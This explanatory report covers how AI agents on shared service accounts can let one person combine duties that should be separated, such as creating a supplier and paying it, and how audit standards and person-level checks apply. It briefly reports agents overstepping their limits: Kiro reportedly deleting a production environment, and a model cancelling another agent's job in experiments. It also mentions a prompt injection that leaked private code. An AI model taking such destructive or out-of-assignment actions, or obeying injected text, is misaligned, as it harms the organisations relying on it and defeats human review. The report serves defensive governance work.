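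Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains why the gap between what an account can do and what its user has been assigned to do is hard to remove. Administrators grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly, while assignments can change every hour. For example, a service account for releasing software may be able to cancel any job in a project, although today's ticket concerns only one. Kanchi argues that organisations can't realistically issue new access policies for every ticket, and that they normally rely on process and review to cover the gap.

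Kanchi studies agents that act outside their assignments, for example by cancelling another agent's job to get ahead. Permissions alone didn't determine whether they did this. In the main experiment, which held permissions fixed, three models never interfered when the instructions didn't list the other agent's job as a possible target. When the instructions listed it, rewarded competition and stated the benefit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials. Alice's agent, by contrast, stays within its assignment. She asked for the payment, so limiting the agent to its assigned task wouldn't stop it.

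Temporary permissions alone do not stop one person from using a shared account to perform two operations that the rules keep separate. Microsoft recommends giving an agent minimal standing access and adding more only while a particular workflow needs it. Suppose Alice asks for a new supplier on Monday, and the account receives permission to create suppliers for a few minutes. On Thursday, she asks for a payment, and the account briefly receives permission to release payments. Alice has obtained both operations, although the account never held both permissions at once. To prevent this, the person or system that grants the temporary permission would have to check what Alice herself may do.

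Even that check wouldn't catch Bob when a dynamic rule allows him both permissions. He can ask an agent to create a supplier and then pay that supplier using his own login. The agent needs only the permission to create suppliers, which the company can't remove without giving up the agent's help with new suppliers.

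## How common is the problem, and what has gone wrong?

Alice and her caterer are invented. Surveys suggest that many real companies let agents share logins, but there doesn't seem to be a public case of someone using a shared agent account to complete a forbidden combination of duties. It also isn't known how many of those accounts would make that possible.

The evidence is easier to weigh if we distinguish between the condition (people share a login), the exposure (someone is able to perform a forbidden combination of actions) and the event (someone performs it).

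| | At the example company | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The purchasing agent uses one service account for everyone | The agent's connection settings |
| Exposure | Alice can have the agent create a supplier and pay it | The account's permissions, the list of people who may run the agent, and the company's rules |
| Event | Alice has the agent create and pay the caterer | Records that link both operations to Alice |

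A company can have the condition without the exposure, for instance if the shared account can only read sales reports.

### Surveys of how agents log in

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 43% of surveyed organisations used a shared or generic service account for their agents. The figure is based on 228 responses to an online survey of IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, ran in January 2026. Baron doesn't explain how CSA recruited the respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though CSA's analysts interpreted the results.

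CSA asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Besides the 43% who chose shared accounts, 52% chose an application or workload identity (a login for a running program), 36% an identity dedicated to the agent, and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure. These add up to 174%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. The 43% is therefore not the share of agents that use shared accounts, and those organisations may also use other types of identity.

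The 43% figure may also miss a lot of sharing. If Alice and Bob both use an agent that has its own dedicated identity, the accounting system records the same name for both, but a respondent might not call that a shared account. A "human user's identity" could be the login of the person making the request, which leaves separation of duties mostly intact, or the login of the person who built the agent, which doesn't. The proportion of organisations where several people act through one login could be well above 43%.

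When CSA asked in the same survey how an agent's access is typically determined, a much smaller share of respondents (11%) said by a shared or generic account. The answers to this question add up to 97%, so respondents probably had to pick one. Many organisations may therefore have some agents on shared accounts without considering that their usual arrangement. Another answer is probably more useful for separation of duties. Only 23% said access depends on the permissions of the human requesting the action, an arrangement that would stop Alice from releasing a payment through the agent.

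The Cloud Security Alliance press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the share at 68%. That figure counts everyone except the 32% who, in the full results, could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly", so it includes anyone who could do it fairly well. In the same results, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its "context or initiator". This is more encouraging because a person-level check needs the initiator, although tracing an action to its context might not identify a person. The release also says that 85% of organisations have agents in production, which is inconsistent with the 18% of respondents who said they used no agents at all.

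Other surveys worded the question differently. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of chief information security officers, found that 21% of organisations use "shared credentials or broad-permission service accounts" to govern agents' access. That figure combines two problems, since an account can have broad permissions without being shared. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) found that shared service accounts were among the three most common ways for agents to log in, along with static API keys and ordinary usernames and passwords. Strata Identity, another seller of identity software, commissioned that survey in September and October 2025. Companies that sell products for this problem ran or sponsored all three surveys. All three found that sharing is common, but they differ on how common it is.

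None of the surveys measured exposure to separation-of-duties conflicts. Suppose three companies told CSA that their agents use a shared service account. One company's account reads sales reports, another's creates suppliers, and the third's both creates suppliers and pays them. Only the third account combines conflicting duties, but all three companies count equally towards the 43%. Baron reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. That is an opinion about excess access in general, and a shared account can allow a forbidden combination of duties even when it has no more access than its agents need.

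### Connector servers and static keys

*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which offer agents tools such as "create supplier". The analysis found that 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. An API key is a string that a program presents instead of a password, and a static key stays valid for a long time. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password.

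The figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study for Astrix. Astrix sells security for agents' credentials and released a tool for protecting static keys along with the results. Skverer searched the code-sharing site GitHub and downloaded the README file, a written introduction to the software, from 5,205 repositories. A language model classified each file. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe between 3,600 and 3,800 servers.

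Nobody checked the servers' code, and Skverer cautions that the model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed credentials. The model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category. The 53%, 8.5% and 26.4% add up to 88%, so each is a share of all the servers. Among servers with an identified credential type, about 86% used static credentials.

A static key isn't necessarily shared, though. If Bob installs an MCP server on his laptop with a token for his own account, only he uses that login. If Dana puts the same kind of token in a server for the whole finance department, everyone acts through her login. The README could be identical in both cases. OAuth doesn't rule out sharing, because a builder can authorise a connection once and let other people use it.

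Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied servers running on the internet rather than published code. They found 28,715 candidates through two security search engines, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

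That OAuth share is more than three times Skverer's, but the two studies mostly measured different logins. Zhou and colleagues tested how an agent logs in to the connector, while Skverer examined how the connector logs in to the target system. A company could use individual logins for the first step and one shared key for the second, and the accounting system would still not receive Alice's name. The OAuth share also depends on which servers are sampled. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 internet-facing servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger sample.

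Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that somebody had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

The closest public incident involves an agent that used a person's permissions. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

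According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as such changes normally would. Requiring that approval is a form of separation of duties, because one engineer makes the change and another has to agree to it.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory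 peer review for access to live production systems.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro worked with the same permissions, Kiro could delete things it shouldn't have been able to. Amazon is right that the engineer could have done this without an agent. But one senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon's explanation doesn't contradict that, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

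Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more directly about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that this event didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. Yet in a statement to The Decoder, AWS described the new safeguards as "following these events", in the plural.

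It is also unclear whether Amazon's software enforced the approval rule. The Financial Times described a second approval as normal, but Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage, so engineers may have been following a custom. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Futurism and the AI Incident Database also cover the story, but they draw on the same newspaper report and add no independent witnesses.

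Kiro used an engineer's role, not a service account that several people shared. Nobody has suggested that AWS couldn't tell who started the work or that anyone was trying to commit fraud, so the outage isn't an example of Alice's problem. If the Financial Times is right, the outage shows that a second-person check can fail to cover an agent's work when a company treats the agent as an extension of the engineer. We can't know whether a reviewer would have objected to deleting the environment.

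The remedy makes sense under either explanation, because a second person can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or make clear whether the requirement covers an agent's production access. A later section discusses whether another agent could serve as the peer.

According to The Decoder, Amazon went further in March 2026, after separate outages on its shopping site, by requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers. The cause was again in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports Amazon's position that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss it.

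### Why a case would be hard to find

Accounting firms warn about shared agent accounts, but there don't seem to be any public audit findings, fraud cases or company disclosures in which an agent used one to perform duties that should have been kept separate. KPMG's guidance, for example, warns that agents could undermine separation of duties by merging steps that companies have traditionally kept apart, and that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail.

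Companies are giving agents this kind of work. In February 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer told investors that the company was deploying agents to "pay and reconcile invoices", according to The Stack. Accountants usually want different people to make payments and reconcile them. Alphabet may well separate the two tasks, but the remark includes no details about accounts or approvals.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that forbidden combinations are rare, because a company could easily have one without noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that serve several people while the organisation keeps no record of whom each task was for. An investigator might then never be able to trace both of Alice's requests to her. Acciarri and Sullivan warn that even good records may be scattered across platforms.

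Some companies don't know which agents they have, so auditors can't examine the permissions of the unlisted ones. A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey published in April found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. In the earlier survey for Strata, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of agents.

Auditors may also overlook conflicts that involve bots. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* warns that the ability to build or trigger bots can create the same weakness as a traditional access conflict, even when it doesn't fit the classic definitions. If an auditor's list of forbidden combinations contains only permissions in the accounting system, it won't include Alice's permission to run the purchasing agent.

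Often nothing visibly goes wrong. If the caterer is real and the invoice is correct, nobody has a reason to complain. The incidents in *Agent Authenticator* were much easier for outsiders to notice. In one, a malicious message on GitHub led an agent to copy private code into a public pull request.

Even a company that notices a problem might classify it as excessive access or user error. In Baron's survey, only 6% of respondents held the person who initiated an agent's unintended action responsible for it, so many investigations may focus on the team that runs the agent. The April survey also found that 65% of respondents had experienced agent-related incidents in the past year, but that figure doesn't show how many, if any, involved a forbidden combination of duties.

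Companies rarely have to publish such findings. The AWS outage became widely known because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later, although Amazon had already written an internal review. An audit note about who requested a caterer's payment is much less likely to get press attention.

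## What do control standards require when an agent uses a shared account?

Control standards generally allow a company to run an agent on a shared account if the company sets conditions for its use. They are much stricter about letting Alice both create a supplier and pay it, because their separation rules are mostly about people and their duties. However, most of these rules were written before agents were common, and a company can easily satisfy some of the account rules without recording who made a request.

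NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, has the most detailed rules. US federal agencies must follow it, and other organisations can choose to. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment-card data, binds companies through their contracts with banks and card brands. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is voluntary, though many customers insist on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US law that applies to companies listed on US markets.

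The table applies each of them to the purchasing agent, assuming the company has decided that nobody may both create a supplier and pay it.

| | The agent uses a shared account | Alice could create and pay a supplier | Alice does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Acceptable on conditions the organisation sets | Breach | Same breach, with a transaction to investigate |
| PCI DSS | Shared logins for exceptional circumstances only, but unclear for agents | No general rule | No general rule, though her actions may have to be traceable to her |
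| ISO/IEC 27001 | Acceptable if justified and approved | Breach, if the company has adopted the control | Same breach |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No specific rule | A weakness whose seriousness depends on the possible loss | Same weakness, and perhaps an error in the accounts |

### NIST's rules on duties and accounts

NIST's separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to define access permissions that support it. The example company would list creating suppliers and releasing payments as duties to separate. If Alice can do both through the agent, her access doesn't support that separation, whatever name appears in the accounting system. The company is then in breach even if she hasn't asked the agent to do anything.

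NIST's explanatory notes are a little looser, because they describe dividing work among "different individuals or roles". They give the aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. Alice can run both the supplier agent and the payments agent without anyone's help, so that risk remains even if the company argues that the agents are two roles. NIST adds that organisations should consider all their systems together, since violations can span several applications.

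The account rules in AC-2 are more permissive. An organisation must decide which types of account it allows, specify who may use them, and review them periodically. An additional rule, AC-2(9), permits shared accounts only on conditions that the organisation defines. NIST warns about the lack of accountability, but a company could still choose conditions its agent already meets.

An administrator might not apply AC-2(9) to the agent, because NIST lists shared accounts and service accounts as separate types. NIST's examples of account types that organizations should consider prohibiting include shared accounts but not service accounts. If the administrator records the agent's login as a service account, perhaps nobody will ask how many people act through it.

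The identification rule, IA-2, requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identity with processes acting on the user's behalf. An agent working for Alice seems to fit that description. For shared accounts, IA-2(5), reproduced in Cloudaware's *IA-2(5) Individual Authentication with Group Authentication (M)(H)*, also requires people to authenticate individually before they get access. Alice already does this when she signs in to the agent platform, so the company can claim to comply even though the accounting system never receives her name. NIST's notes on IA-2, quoted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, don't settle the matter, since they provide only that organisations "may require" unique identification of the individuals in group accounts.

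The rule that best fits Alice's case is AC-6(8), which prevents software the organisation has named from running with higher privileges than the person using it. NIST explains that such software can indirectly give people more privileges than they were assigned, which is how Alice gets to release a payment. The rule wouldn't stop Bob if he already has both permissions.

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, determines which of these controls bind a cloud provider. According to its *Access Control (AC)*, AC-5 and AC-2(9) apply to services in Classes C and D, while AC-6(8) applies only in Class D, where it covers all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. A provider could presumably exempt an agent by documenting it. FedRAMP doesn't require AC-3(2) in any of these classes. That control, dual authorisation, would require two authorised individuals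 to approve a sensitive action before it happens.

### Payment-card rules

PCI DSS is stricter about sharing. PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, explains in *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* that companies must prevent the use of shared logins except in exceptional circumstances, such as emergency administrator access. The council wants every action to be attributable to an individual user ID. An agent that Alice and Bob use every day is hardly exceptional, and if it runs on Dana's personal login, the company is close to doing what the rule prohibits.

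WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges* reproduces one of the requirements specific to service accounts. It limits each account to the least privileges the application needs to operate. This does little to separate duties when the finance department needs its agent to both create suppliers and release payments.

As quoted by SECURITM, Requirement 8.6.1 allows "interactive use" of service accounts only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. Management must approve the use, somebody must confirm the user's identity, and every action must be attributable to an individual user. The requirement was a best practice until 31 March 2025 and is now mandatory.

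It isn't clear whether asking an agent to do something counts as interactive use. PCI's glossary describes an interactive login as an individual providing credentials to log in directly to the account. The agent logs in for Alice, so 8.6.1 probably doesn't apply if an assessor reads it literally. But according to WithPCI, the rule is meant to hold service accounts to the same kind of accountability as individual accounts, and Alice has much more control over the agent than she would over a nightly batch job. Recording her name would be sensible under either reading.

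PCI DSS might not apply to the caterer's payment, since the company could pay by bank transfer from a system that holds no card data. The standard also has no general ban on creating and paying the same supplier. The Art of Service's *AC-5 Separation of Duties* matches NIST's rule to eight PCI DSS controls, but these include controls such as splitting knowledge of encryption keys between people. A company could satisfy all eight and still let Alice pay her own shell company.

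### ISO 27001 and financial reporting

Control 5.3 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 requires organisations to segregate conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility. It doesn't mention users or accounts. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, warns against giving "persons" conflicting roles, but allows shared identities if there is a business need and they are approved and documented. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. Once it has adopted 5.3 and decided that creating suppliers and paying them are conflicting duties, it would struggle to justify exempting an agent from the rule.

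Sarbanes-Oxley is less specific about technology but probably matters more for supplier payments. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, these controls include reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as management and directors have authorised. A company that uses a shared account can meet this requirement if another control stops unauthorised payments.

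Auditors of listed companies apply AS 2201, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They judge a weakness by whether the company's controls have a reasonable possibility of missing a misstatement in its accounts, and by how large that misstatement could be. No misstatement has to have happened. If Alice could pay a shell company through the agent and nothing else would catch it, the company has a deficiency even if every caterer paid so far has been real.

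The size of the possible loss then determines how serious the deficiency is. If the accounting system caps the agent's payments at $500 each and $5,000 a month, a large company's auditor is unlikely to call the deficiency a material weakness, which is the most serious category and must be disclosed by management. Without a cap, it could be one. An auditor would also consider whether somebody reviews the payments afterward.

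### Guidance written for agents

None of the official guidance on agents described here is binding, and some of it is still in draft. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Who Is That Agent?*, a blog post about NIST's work, lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

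*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for NIST also from February, asks for comments on how agents should act on behalf of users and how to trace their actions to a human authorisation. It proposes linking user identities to agents, which a person-level check requires. But it doesn't mention separation of duties, and its three suggested uses are office work, security and software development, not payments.

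NIST was firmer in *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based partly on those comments. The post calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and a particular problem for financial transactions. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the user or system operating it. The system option would let a company bind the purchasing agent to the finance department's software without ever recording Alice's name. NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

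Much of the other guidance also concentrates on identifying the agent. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recognises that an agent may act for many users at once. It recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's code and model. An auditor could then tell which agent created the caterer, but would still need a separate record of who requested it.

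Enterprise Security Tech reports that 2026 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and allied agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. Its report describes how a compromised agent could approve payments while appearing legitimate in the logs. One executive it quotes wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it may do. That would make Dana answerable for the purchasing agent, but she still wouldn't know about each request.

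Some guidance is mainly meant to keep attackers out. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens, but Alice doesn't need to steal one. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, includes identity and privilege abuse in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, includes least privilege for agents in its AI governance framework. The OWASP list and the FINOS framework are voluntary, as is the advice from accounting firms such as KPMG.

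### When a company is too small to split duties

A company with one bookkeeper can't always divide purchasing among three people. AS 2201 recognises that smaller companies may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties and may use alternative controls, which the auditor has to evaluate. ISO/IEC 27002 similarly suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision. These are compensating controls, meaning checks that reduce the risk when a company can't split the duties.

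For the purchasing agent, the owner might review every new supplier and its first payment, comparing the supplier's bank details and invoice with evidence that the company received goods or services. If the agent sets up 200 suppliers a year, the owner would review about four a week. The owner doesn't need to know who requested each step, because the review covers all of them. If the owner also uses the agent for purchasing, somebody else, perhaps an outside accountant, would have to review the owner's requests.

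Under AS 2201, a review counts as a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. An owner who looks at total monthly spending might notice a $200,000 payment but miss twenty payments of $10,000 spread over a year. Timing also matters because a review three months later may find the shell company after the money is gone.

PCI DSS is stricter. A company may use a compensating control only when a legitimate, documented constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement, and the control must match the requirement's intent and rigour. Saving setup time with a shared login probably wouldn't count as a legitimate constraint.

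A confirmation prompt is a poor substitute for any of these reviews, even if it goes to someone other than Alice. NIST warns in its August post that people who receive too many prompts start clicking "allow" by reflex.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor has to establish what people could do through the agent during the whole audit period. If Dana switched the agent from her own login to a service account last month, a screenshot of today's settings won't show what people could do through it before the switch.

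| What the auditor wants to know | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Which login the agent used | Connection settings, with the date of each change |
| What that login could do | Its permissions and payment limits in the accounting system |
| Who could act through it | Lists of people who could run or edit the agent |
| Who requested each operation | The agent platform's records, matched to the accounting system's log |
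| Whether anyone reviewed the result | The reviewer's name, the items checked and the follow-up on problems |

The company also needs a written list of forbidden combinations of duties. Earlier FedRAMP guidance, which Cloudaware's *AC-5 Separation of Duties (M)(H)* reproduces, let cloud providers attach a separation-of-duties matrix to their security plan. FedRAMP's current page no longer includes that guidance, but a matrix is still a convenient way to show an auditor which duties conflict. The matrix should also cover permission to run the purchasing agent.

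Schellman, a compliance assessment firm, recommends logging all interactive use of service accounts under PCI DSS, authorised or not, and keeping a ticket that records the authorisation. Comparing the log with the tickets could reveal work that had no approval, since the tickets alone would show only the requests that somebody reported.

The logs need protection. NIST's notes on AC-5 recommend that the people who administer access don't also administer audit functions. If Dana can both change the agent's permissions and delete its run history, an auditor has less reason to trust the history, even if Dana has never tampered with it.

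Agents also complicate how auditors test automated controls. AS 2201 lets auditors rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control in some circumstances, provided the program hasn't changed. This approach suits a fixed rule that blocks a user from releasing payments much better than an agent that decides whether an invoice looks acceptable, because one correct decision by the agent is weak evidence about the next. An auditor would want a larger sample of the agent's decisions and a history of changes to its model, instructions and tools.

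## How can a forbidden combination be found before an agent runs?

A company can work out in advance who could complete a forbidden combination. Accounting software has long done this by comparing the permissions on each account. With agents, the company has to start with what each person can do directly and add whatever that person can do through an agent.

### A static rule in formal terms

Li and colleagues define a static rule by a list of n permissions and a threshold k, which is at least 2 and at most n. The rule holds if no group of fewer than k people has all n permissions between them. They write it as ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, and it holds when, for any k − 1 users,

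permissions(u₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

This means that even if these users pool their permissions, they lack at least one on the list. The example company's rule lists two permissions, "create supplier" and "release payment", and has a threshold of two, so nobody may hold both.

Rules that require more than two people matter in longer processes. Li and colleagues describe a purchase that takes four permissions: to place the order, record the invoice, confirm that the goods arrived and authorise payment. One rule requires at least three people, and another forbids anyone from both ordering and paying. In their example, one employee can confirm goods and authorise payment, while a colleague can order and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but the two can complete the purchase together, which breaks the three-person rule.

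With a threshold of two, the software only has to collect each person's permissions and check whether anyone has the whole list. With a threshold of three, it has to check pairs of people, and with four, groups of three. A company with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large case.

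Software usually avoids this problem by making certain roles mutually exclusive. When an administrator gives Bob a new role, the software only has to compare it with Bob's other roles. But someone still has to check that the exclusions enforce the intended rule, and Li and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete too, even when each exclusion covers just two roles and the rule only restricts what one person can hold.

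The difficulty may be manageable. Companies need to repeat that verification only when the permissions inside roles change, and they have far fewer roles than users. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. They also show how to turn the problem into one that existing solvers handle well in most cases. For computational reasons, they favour checking permissions directly when a rule has a low threshold, although role checks may take less work from day to day.

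The safety problem is, roughly, whether someone could gain access they shouldn't have. Tan and Ray (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied it in next-generation access control (NGAC), a newer permission model. They found that the problem is also coNP-complete there under mild assumptions, and that realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes came close to the worst case for their algorithm.

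### A person's reach

To extend the static rule to agents, define a person's reach as their own permissions plus those of every agent they can direct or edit:

reach(Alice) = permissions(Alice) ∪ permissions(every agent Alice can direct or edit)

Alice has a conflict if her reach contains a forbidden combination. This definition adapts Li and colleagues' rule and is not an established one. The only change is to replace each person's permissions with their reach, so a rule with a threshold of two is still easy to check.

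The access a user gains through an agent depends on whose login the agent uses. If the purchasing agent logs in as Alice, the requester, she gains no new access. If it uses Dana's login or a service account, Alice can also do anything the agent can do with that login.

Editors count because they can change what the agent does. Someone who can edit the purchasing agent but not run it could add an instruction to pay a certain supplier during the next scheduled run. If editors can also attach stored logins to the agent, their reach should include every login they can attach.

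People can also direct an agent indirectly. If the supplier agent can pass requests to the payments agent, anyone who can run the supplier agent may be able to use both agents' permissions.

The closest published idea is probably "effective autonomy", which *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines as an agent's own actions plus those of every agent it can influence. Parisel assumes that one agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate. The company sets a threshold so that the analysis includes only the links with the most potential for harm. Communication counts in both directions, because the answer to a delegated task can influence the agent that delegated it. By that reasoning, someone who can run only the payments agent might also be able to influence the supplier agent.

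Parisel's calculation includes only agents, so it gives the same result whether the purchasing agent has one user or forty. An engineering guide quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* likewise defines separation of duties by agent, as dividing responsibilities so that no single agent can control an entire sensitive workflow. Alice's two narrow agents would pass this test.

### Forty people and one account

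Suppose 25 people in the finance department can create suppliers and 15 others can release payments. None of the 40 has both permissions, but all of them are allowed to run the purchasing agent, whose service account has both. This arrangement is plausible, since AWS says many early attempts to connect agents to SAP, a widely used business system, sent every request through one shared service user.

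| Type of report | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| Account-level, including service accounts | 1 |
| Account-level, excluding service accounts | 0 |
| Person-level | 40 |

An administrator who sees one conflict, on an account that belongs to no one, might reasonably give it low priority. The person-level report lists 40 people who could each create a supplier and pay it. All 40 conflicts have the same cause, so one change could remove them all.

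Splitting the agent into a supplier agent and a payments agent lowers the account-level count from one to zero, but the person-level count stays at 40 if all 40 people can run both. To bring that count to zero, the company also has to limit the supplier agent to the 25 people who create suppliers and the payments agent to the 15 who release payments. If an administrator forgets to remove three supplier clerks from the payments agent's list, the person-level count is three.

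The company might instead try to limit the agent to permissions that all its users share. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents have no standardised way to do this. It gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a chat channel and could reveal salaries to people who aren't allowed to see them. For the purchasing agent, the limit would remove the conflict but also make the agent useless, because the 25 users and the 15 users share neither permission.

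### Listing agents and the people behind them

A company could produce the person-level report as follows:

1. List every agent, its connections, the people who may run it and the people who may edit it.
2. Replace each group with the names of its members, and link each person's accounts to one another.
3. Match the agent's tools and permissions to business operations such as "release payment".
4. Calculate each person's reach, including agents that their agents can call.
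5. Compare each reach with the company's list of forbidden combinations.
6. Rank the results.

The inventory can be the hardest part, since many companies don't know which agents they have. Microsoft says the agent registry in Entra, its identity service, provides a complete inventory and gives every new agent an identity. SailPoint, which sells software for reviewing access, has connectors that can discover agents from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, Amazon and several others, according to techpartner.news' *SailPoint enhances identity security with AI-powered capabilities*. AWS says the SailPoint product also covers indirect access, which could help with agents that call other agents. But a script on Bob's laptop that uses a static key may not appear in any of these lists.

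The check also needs an accurate list of who can use each agent. In Oracle's AI Agent Studio, a general role lets employees chat with agents, but Oracle says the settings for each agent team usually determine which agents a person can see. Counting everyone with the general role would therefore overstate the number of conflicts. Oracle also suggests that administrators will need to run agents, so many editors will also be users.

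If an agent's audience is a group, the company needs the names of everyone in it, including members of nested groups. For an agent in a chat channel, the audience may be everyone in the channel, in which case new members gain access through the agent as soon as they join.

### Matching tools to business operations

The separation rule covers creating suppliers and releasing payments, while an agent's settings list tools and logins. The company has to work out which tools and logins allow each of those actions, and the settings often understate what the agent can do. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that once an agent logs in to a Model Context Protocol server, it can use every tool there, because the server doesn't check credentials for each tool.

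A single permission can also cover many operations. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one broad permission on a user's GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can write. If a company forbids people from approving their own code changes, someone has to check whether any of those 16 tools can approve a change.

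Sometimes you can't tell from a tool's name which business operation it will perform. In Microsoft's server for Dynamics 365, the tool "click_control" selects a control on a form. The click might create a supplier on one form and release a payment on another. Microsoft explains that an agent gets all the server's tools at once and that only its security role limits them. The company should therefore check the role for forbidden combinations and can mostly ignore the list of tools.

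*ToolGuardian* (2026) proposes describing each tool by its capabilities and effects, then applying rules to combinations of tools as well as to single calls. All three complete versions of the system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and performance fell substantially without the rules for combinations. The test was small, and its scenarios involved risks such as reading sensitive data and then sending it over a network. Still, a description such as "adds a payee" would be much more useful in a separation-of-duties check than "click_control".

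### What existing products check

Dynamics 365 has a built-in check for separation-of-duties conflicts. Each rule names two conflicting duties, which are bundles of permissions for part of a business process. For example, Microsoft's *Describe security capabilities in finance and operations apps* pairs "Maintain vendor masters" with "Maintain vendor payments", which cover creating and paying suppliers. An administrator also records how severe the risk is and how the company reduces it.

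According to Microsoft's *Identify and resolve conflicts in segregation of duties*, creating a rule doesn't check existing access. An administrator has to run one check for conflicting duties within each role and another for conflicts across each user's roles. The software then enforces the rule whenever someone changes or assigns a role. If a new assignment causes a conflict, an administrator must either deny it or allow it and give a reason.

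This check should cover an agent's service account, because agents that use the Dynamics 365 server must log in as a valid user, according to Microsoft's *The autonomous enterprise* (2025). In the 40-person example, it would find the one account with both duties. But Microsoft notes that the software doesn't currently check for conflicts when users get their roles through Active Directory groups. If the purchasing agent's account gets its roles that way, the check may find no conflicts.

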